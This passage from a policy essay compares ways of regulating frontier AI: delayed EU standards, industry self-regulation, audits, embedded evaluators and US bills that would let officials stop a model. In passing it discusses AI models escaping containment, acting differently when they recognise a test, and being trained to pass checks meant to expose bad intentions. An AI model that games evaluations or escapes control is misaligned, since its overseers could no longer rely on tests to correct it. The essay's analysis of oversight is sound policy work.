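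By 2 August 2026, when most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply, the Official Journal had not cited a single AI Act standard. Companies could legally have complied without standards, but they would have had to work out for themselves what the Act required and prove they had done it. Legislators instead postponed the duties through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days before the deadline. The regulation attributes higher compliance costs to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

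Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". But if the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have only about three months to adapt. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which give the drafters less reason to expect another extension.

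There is no good evidence that companies deliberately slowed the drafting. But a company that wants to postpone its duties benefits when a committee it sits on runs late, and legislators should expect this incentive whenever they make a law depend on standards that don't exist yet.

### Why general-purpose models got a code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act took effect. No standards committee could have met that deadline, and researchers were still inventing the tests. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice, which could appear sooner and required less agreement than a standard.

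The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to lead four working groups. They began in September 2024, published three drafts for comment, and finished in July 2025. Unlike JTC 21, which needed its members to agree, the experts could decide on the wording themselves when comments conflicted. This made the process much faster and gave the experts considerable influence.

The organisers held separate workshops for developers, which gave them more access to these experts than most other participants had. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this access let developers weaken the code. The third draft had moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. This fits the complaint, but outsiders can't easily tell whose comments caused the change. The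 US government also lobbied against the code. However, the requirement for independent evaluation and Meta's refusal to sign suggest that developers did not get everything they wanted.

The code has less legal force than a cited standard, and the Omnibus limited it further. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have extended it to companies that had not signed. The replacement paragraph, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), omits that power. The Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

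### What the available documents leave open

A developer can consult several documents if it wants to test whether its new model would escape from a computer environment meant to contain it, which is one form of loss of control. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to have a risk assessment process, make someone responsible and keep records, and an outside body can certify that it does so. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups good practice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. CAISI published draft guidance in January 2026 on running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, publishes reports on how its members assess dangerous capabilities.

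A developer that followed all of this would probably make fewer careless mistakes. But it would still have to decide for itself which escape routes to test, which tools to give the model, how many attempts to run and how many escapes to tolerate.

The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If a model makes 300 independent attempts at a task and never escapes, a statistician can be 95% confident that its true escape rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the developer runs 10 million similar tasks a year, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100,000 escapes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million attempts without an escape. Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise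 a test.

No standard settles these questions, and it may be too early to write one that does. Nguyen, Tabassi (previously NIST's chief adviser on AI) and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". They recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a company's procedures, because a certificate based on one test of one model soon becomes outdated. This is sensible, but certifying the procedures doesn't ensure that the tests themselves are good.

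### What made FINRA and INPO work

Industries have sometimes written effective rules for themselves. The two American bodies that people most often suggest as models for AI are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants.

FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines those that break the rules. It must file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that can add to or delete from them. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

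INPO relies more on pressure from other companies. The nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they expected another accident anywhere to threaten the whole industry. Its inspectors rate each plant, and it shares the ratings privately with the heads of all member companies. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The owners of other reactors may have to pay more than $150 million per reactor towards a large accident through the industry's shared insurance pool.

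Pressure from other companies was not always enough without action by a regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

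The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

An earlier Lawfare article argued that the Frontier Model Forum could become the basis of a similar body for AI, since every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. The table shows what the Forum would still lack.

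| | FINRA | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, but every US nuclear operator joined | Voluntary, and xAI was outside the Forum |
| Penalty for ignoring the body | Fines or exclusion from the business | Higher insurance costs and pressure from other members | Mostly bad publicity |
| Government support | The SEC approves and can change its rules | A regulator can close unsafe plants | No agency enforces the Forum's guidance |
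| Paying for another member's failure | Brokers fund a scheme for customers of failed firms | Owners share the cost of a large accident | No shared fund |
| Measures of good performance | Detailed rules on matters such as capital | Shutdowns, radiation doses and equipment failures | Little agreement |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak when INPO began, since most utilities served separate areas | Strong |

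Legislators could supply some of the missing conditions by making membership compulsory or creating a shared insurance pool, but they can't make the companies stop competing or make a test valid by law. FINRA doesn't depend on trust between its members, so it is the more realistic model for compliance. However, it has never had to enforce rules against dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

### Should AI companies write their own rules?

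The FINRA model gained influential supporters in the summer of 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. It would test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of offering them in the United States. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was unclear how the administration would fund the body or what tests it would require. The plan was reportedly still under consideration in early September, but the White House accord later that month created no such body.

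One objection is that companies would write rules that suit themselves. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the issuers of bad mortgage investments and gave those investments good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, and Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. But the SEC, a government regulator, also missed the fraud, despite detailed warnings.

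Similar worries about influence led Corporate Europe Observatory to complain to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee's members. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission can't look up their employers there. An "independent" could also be a consultant with clients in the industry. The Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

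Supporters of industry involvement reply that nobody else knows enough to write the standards. The Commission argues that applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems and lose their technical knowledge. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and he doesn't expect Congress to let a government agency pay that much. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* also points out that companies already influence policy, and a formal body would at least make them do some of it in public.

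This is a strong argument for consulting the companies and hiring people who have worked for them, but a weaker one for letting them decide. Thomas himself would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does, and have technical staff draft the rules. If the body failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could impose one. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would bar industry money from the process of defining what "safe" means, though they would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools. The European code shows that independent experts can write detailed rules for frontier models with industry advice, although they left each company to choose its own risk thresholds.

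American law limits how far Congress could delegate these decisions. Courts have generally held that a private body can't make binding rules without government supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, argues that FINRA's whole structure is unconstitutional and that Congress should not copy it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warns that a body able to revoke a developer's certification could decide whether the developer may sell its product. A developer facing that decision would need a prompt appeal, particularly if its competitors had helped write the rules.

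It is probably best for engineers at AI companies to measure a risk and for a legislature or regulator to decide how much of it to accept. The engineers are well placed to design an escape test and to work out how many attempts would show that a model escapes less than once in a million tasks, but they have no special authority to decide whether that rate is safe enough for everyone else. The legislature or regulator should make that decision, even if it has to start with a rough limit and revise it as the tests improve.

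## Who checks that developers comply?

Once a regulator sets a limit on a risk, somebody must check that the developer measured the risk honestly and kept its promises. A good checker needs to see much of the company's private work, but companies show the most to people they pay or trust, who may be reluctant to embarrass them. The table compares four ways of handling this conflict.

| Who checks | What they see | Who pays | What they may publish | What follows a bad finding |
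|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers, such as CAISI | Models the developer agrees to share, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | Selected results, without company secrets | Advice, which the developer can ignore |
| Auditors the developer hires, as in Illinois from 2028 | Records and unredacted documents needed for the audit | The developer | Nothing themselves; the developer publishes a redacted report | Recommendations, and possibly a lawsuit by the attorney general |
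| Auditors the state assigns, an option in Anthropic's proposal | Unredacted risk reports and the most capable models | A shared fund or the government | Their own review, without confidential details | Whatever powers legislators give the agency |
| Evaluators embedded in the company, as at Anthropic since October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Their conclusions, with some evidence removed | Bad publicity |

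People use "audit" for two different jobs. An auditor in the strict sense compares what a company did with what it wrote down, and would easily catch Alder, the imaginary developer that claimed two teams had tested its safeguards when only one had finished. An evaluator judges how dangerous a model is, which takes scientific skill as well as access to the files.

### Illinois lets the company choose its auditor

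Illinois requires an audit in the strict sense. Under the text the General Assembly passed, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

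Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must judge compliance, explain its methods, and disclose conflicts of interest.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. State officials also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the statute grants this only "with redactions", so they may struggle to tell whether the company removed protected information or something merely embarrassing. The company must, however, explain what kind of information it removed and why.

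Illinois can penalise a company that skips the audit. There is no extra penalty for doing badly in it, but the attorney general can sue over any violations the auditor finds.

The rule on fees prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. This gives auditors who want to keep the contract a reason to be less strict.

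### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years and published the results in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013).

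They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made three changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of honest work.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

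Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many auditors had written down a number just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The difference remained when the researchers compared work by the same audit firms in both groups, so the new system had not merely attracted more honest firms.

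Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. This is a moderate improvement, but the researchers had changed only how the auditors worked, not the pollution limits.

The trial can't show how much each of the three changes contributed. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and accurate information may achieve little if nobody acts on it. A second experiment by the same economists, published in 2018, roughly doubled inspections at some plants but barely reduced pollution, because officials mostly punished extreme violators and the extra inspections found few of them.

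### What carries over to about five developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If evaluating each of five frontier developers cost $20 million a year, the total would be $100 million. Even if one developer with $20 billion in annual revenue paid all of it, that would take only 0.5% of its revenue.

Random assignment would help less with AI evaluators than it did with auditors in Gujarat, where an auditor who upset one plant could work for hundreds of others. An AI evaluator has only about five developers to evaluate, and they also provide the models it needs for its research and may one day employ its staff. Random assignment would stop a developer from dismissing a strict evaluator, but it wouldn't remove these other ties. Evaluators also specialize. An expert in biological weapons can't easily take over a study of loss of control, so a job may have only two qualified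 teams, and choosing between them at random would make little difference.

The re-checks would be hardest to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model if they give it different tools or instructions. In September, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing put "the cart before the horse". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can confirm or refute, and training may have taught models to do well on the benchmarks meant to reveal bad intentions. A second team could expose invented results by repeating a sample of tests on the same version of a model with the same tools, but this would not expose a badly designed test.

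Anthropic's June proposal borrows two of the three features tried in Gujarat. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign the top-rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay them. The proposal presents these measures as options. Its core requirement is that a developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator who has no financial interest in it.

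This evaluator would assess more than an Illinois auditor does. Anthropic's proposal would let it read the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the developer's most capable models and question the staff. It would then publish a review saying whether the developer's analysis was sound, whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. Birch, the imaginary company that kept its very limited promises, might pass the Illinois audit but would probably get a bad review from this evaluator. The agency could also act if the evaluator had lacked enough time or access, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

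### Competing private regulators

In "Regulatory Markets" (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might require that fewer than one in a million tasks end with a model escaping its controls. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and check compliance. The regulators would compete on price and methods, and the government would monitor their results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

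A private regulator could pay engineers what AI companies pay and replace an outdated test without waiting for officials. Two private regulators might also try different methods, and governments could learn which worked better.

Competition between regulators only improves quality if the government can tell a good regulator from a bad one. It could do that for frequent harms, such as AI-enabled fraud. But catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for years. Developers, meanwhile, could see at once which was cheaper and less demanding. If there were five developers of similar size, a regulator that lost one client would lose a fifth of the market. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent a race towards leniency, so officials would still need enough expertise to judge the regulators' work.

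California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, adapted the idea. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. Certification would have been voluntary, whereas Hadfield and Clark wanted to require developers to have a regulator. The bill did not pass that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has promoted similar legislation in other states and calls the certifying bodies independent verification organisations.

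The defence in SB 813 would have given developers a reason to buy certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier more valuable to them. If the certifier missed a danger, injured people might have found it harder to win compensation. A law that required developers to buy certification, as in the original proposal, would not need to offer them this defence.

### Evaluators inside the company

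An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work in the company's offices for long periods. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions as managers make them and talk to employees. Such access could be especially useful for models that a company uses only internally.

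Anthropic announced its first such arrangement in September 2026 with Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and has built much of its own work around Claude, which gives it other reasons to want Anthropic to do well.

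In October Anthropic also gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

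The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used the exception to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know whether they have to take those findings on trust.

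Leaving some secrets out of the published report is reasonable, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could itself add to the danger. But the public must then trust METR's judgement about what to leave out, and no official has a right to read the full version. Illinois's audits have the same problem. A law could require the evaluator to give a regulator the complete report in confidence, which would protect the method and let someone outside the arrangement check the reasoning.

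METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

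Some critics still think the arrangement is mostly for show. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the independence rules that accountants must follow. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it has shared a research centre with some of them. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would be expensive to buy. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

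The published disagreements are decent evidence against the charge that METR will simply approve what it is shown. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something that threatened a major product launch. Gyges's point about access is the hardest to answer, since an evaluator that the developer can remove has a reason to press only some of its objections. Legislation could fix this by giving evaluators a right to stay, and Amodei now includes embedded evaluators among the principles he wants Congress to adopt.

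Giving outside evaluators access to developers also creates a new target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be much more attractive to a foreign intelligence service, so Anthropic's proposal would require outside evaluators to meet security standards too.

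### The lesson from Boeing

Aviation shows the risk of relying on people inside a company to check its compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do part of its certification work. Under a programme it joined in 2009, Boeing selected and paid employees who approved parts of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Investigators for a US House committee later found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about safety problems on the aircraft and had not told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure in this role. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's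 control over who could serve as a representative and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work.

METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because their careers don't depend on managers at the company they are checking. But they are worse off when they find a problem, because they can take it to Anthropic or to the public, whereas Boeing's representatives could have taken it to an agency that could keep the aircraft from flying.

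Delegation reduces the staff and money a regulator needs. In 2019 the acting head of the FAA told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. American airlines had also built up an excellent safety record while manufacturers certified much of their own work. But the staffing argument is much weaker for AI, because only a few companies build frontier models, while thousands of different aircraft parts need approval.

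### Can the government do the testing?

CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and agreed to provide major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could combine them with another technique to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

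Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that no private evaluator should have. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October to use both government and private testers. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports an aide's suggestion that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while a private group might be better at testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape. Under the proposal, independent auditors would check that companies met federal standards. The proposal was a set of principles with no bill text, and it didn't settle how the standards would be enforced.

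OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would go further than the current agreements by making CAISI's evaluation compulsory before the most capable models are released. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concludes that such a testing requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

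Even a tester with enough staff for a year's evaluations could fall behind when several developers submit models at once. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and one CAISI team needs 30 days to evaluate a model. Three teams could complete about 36 evaluations a year, more than the 30 required. But developers often release models soon after their rivals do. If all five submitted one in the same week and CAISI had a 30-day deadline, its teams could finish only three, and the other two developers could release their models untested.

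Hiring more teams would be difficult. Khan estimates that a draft House bill would give CAISI about $100 million a year. If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the whole budget would pay for at most 100, with nothing left for biologists, offices or classified computers. Most people with the right experience have worked at an AI company and may want to return, so the agency would need conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before its staff could join a developer they had tested.

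Private evaluators face the same shortage. METR's entire staff is about as large as the European AI Office's model evaluation unit. Anthropic accepts that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. The shortage is probably less serious for Illinois-style audits, because accounting firms already know how to check records and internal controls and can hire a few technical specialists. It is much worse for judging whether a model would try to escape, because even specialists disagree about how to test for that.

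Khan thinks Congress should consider having government staff do the audits as well. Private assessors are useful when a government has too many products to check, as with the cloud-computing services that federal agencies buy. But there are around five frontier developers, so building one good public team might be quicker than licensing a new industry of private assessors, and nobody on that team would need to please a client. The number of assessments could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, so Khan accepts that a mixture of public and private assessors may be reasonable.

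A government monopoly on testing would also have dangers. The Commerce Department never published the assessment behind its June restrictions on Anthropic's models, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence justified them. Private evaluators with the same access as officials could contradict a government that exaggerated a risk, or ignored one to help a favoured company. That is a good reason to keep some private evaluators, even if government testers do most of the work.

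Legislators must decide what happens when testing runs late, whoever does the testing. OpenAI's rule would address a fair concern by protecting developers from an agency that delays indefinitely, but developers would also benefit when the agency was short of staff. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger an extension of limited length. Developers would then have a reason to want the testers to be well funded.

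## Should a government be able to stop a model?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can do little unless somebody has the power to stop it. The European Commission can already tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. No US statute gives officials a power specific to AI models, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. Several members of Congress now want to create such a power. Some would let developers release a model unless officials find a serious danger, while others would make developers wait for approval.

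### From licences to emergency orders

Licensing first got wide attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to "take that license away". Two months later Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They described ways to enforce safety standards, ranging from voluntary compliance to requiring a licence to deploy a model and perhaps even to train one. They pointed to licensing in aviation and banking, but warned that licensing AI could slow innovation and that large companies might capture the regulator.

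Support then declined. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of that September would have set up compulsory testing in the Energy Department. However, the bill left permanent licensing rules to a later plan.

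By June 2026 Amodei was calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Several federal proposals followed, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
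| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican); introduced 23 July | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies |
| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat); introduced 23 July | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate talks | No bill; stalled in late September | The government could block unsafe models, alongside a duty of care |
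| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked 16 October | A federal court could block a model at the Commerce Department's request |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan; November | Adds corrective orders, which tell a developer to fix a problem |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican); outline 19 November, discussion draft in early December | Officials could use an emergency power against a serious and immediate danger |
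| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat); introduced in early December | Developers could not release an advanced model without approval |

An order to stop a model achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. The Kill Switch bill would address this by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the government's emergency power.

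*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care and a power to block releases. Only the blocking power would have let officials stop a release before any harm occurred.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call its power a "targeted emergency authority" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). They were still asking experts for comments on the text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford rate it and the MONITOR Act as the most comprehensive bills so far in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Only the MONITOR Act, of these proposals, would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think that Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But a statute could also give developers a published standard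 and a right of appeal.

### An order under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how an emergency power might work. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House sent it to two committees, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

If the commerce secretary decides that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary can serve a provisional order that takes effect at once. The secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order can cover training and internal use as well as release, and it can be partial, for example by cutting off only one group of users.

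The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April, after showing the developer the evidence. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses by 15 April. A final order issued on 10 April lasts until 9 July. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

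A developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, unless it claimed that the law was unconstitutional. In this example, it would wait 40 days. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill they could have ended before any judge considered the evidence. But Anthropic would have had a right to see that evidence, and the secretary would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

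The bill would also be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But this limit would apply only when officials give that risk as their reason. A future secretary could argue that diversion to foreign military intelligence, the ground cited in June, is a different reason and restrict a model under another law.

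The trigger is less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires that the risk exist now, but not that the disaster be close. A secretary could say that almost any model that is very good at hacking meets it, though a judge might well insist on more.

The bill would also miss some models because it applies only above 10^26 FLOP. It would not cover the imaginary Heron model from the European example or most of the Claude models released in 2026. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

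The power to suspend models might not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, but that the government could still act only on large events. OpenAI would probably have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, but the secretary could have suspended the models only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted in August to add rules on containing models during tests. Such rules could do more than an emergency order to address an intrusion that nobody notices until it is over.

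Trahan's corrective orders address another weakness by giving officials an option between a recommendation and a shutdown. Under the July text, licensed outside bodies would judge whether the benefits of the largest developers' models outweigh their catastrophic risks. If they judged that a model's benefits did not, they would recommend changes and the developer would have to respond within 14 days, but the text sets no penalty for declining to make the changes. A model that failed this test could stay in use unless the risk was imminent.

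### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

Anthropic's June framework limited officials differently, by letting an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offered several optional protections against misuse of this power. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy, except that in an emergency it could impose temporary restrictions, which would end unless a court upheld them.

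The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. *Politico* published it on 16 October, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines it. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, regardless of what an outside evaluator had already found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

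Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law, because state courts could no longer suspend one on catastrophic-risk grounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

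Anthropic had understandable reasons to want a judge involved after its experience in June, and American law often requires a court order. But a judge who must weigh the harm of blocking a model should also have to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. However, the draft dropped much of the power to stop a model that the company had proposed four months earlier.

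A court order can also be quick. In federal court, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing from the other side if the emergency justifies it. Such an order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law could let the secretary suspend a model immediately but require a judge's approval within, say, five days. This would be much quicker than the leaked draft and would protect a developer more than the 40 days in the FRONTIER Act.

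### A wait before AI builds the next AI

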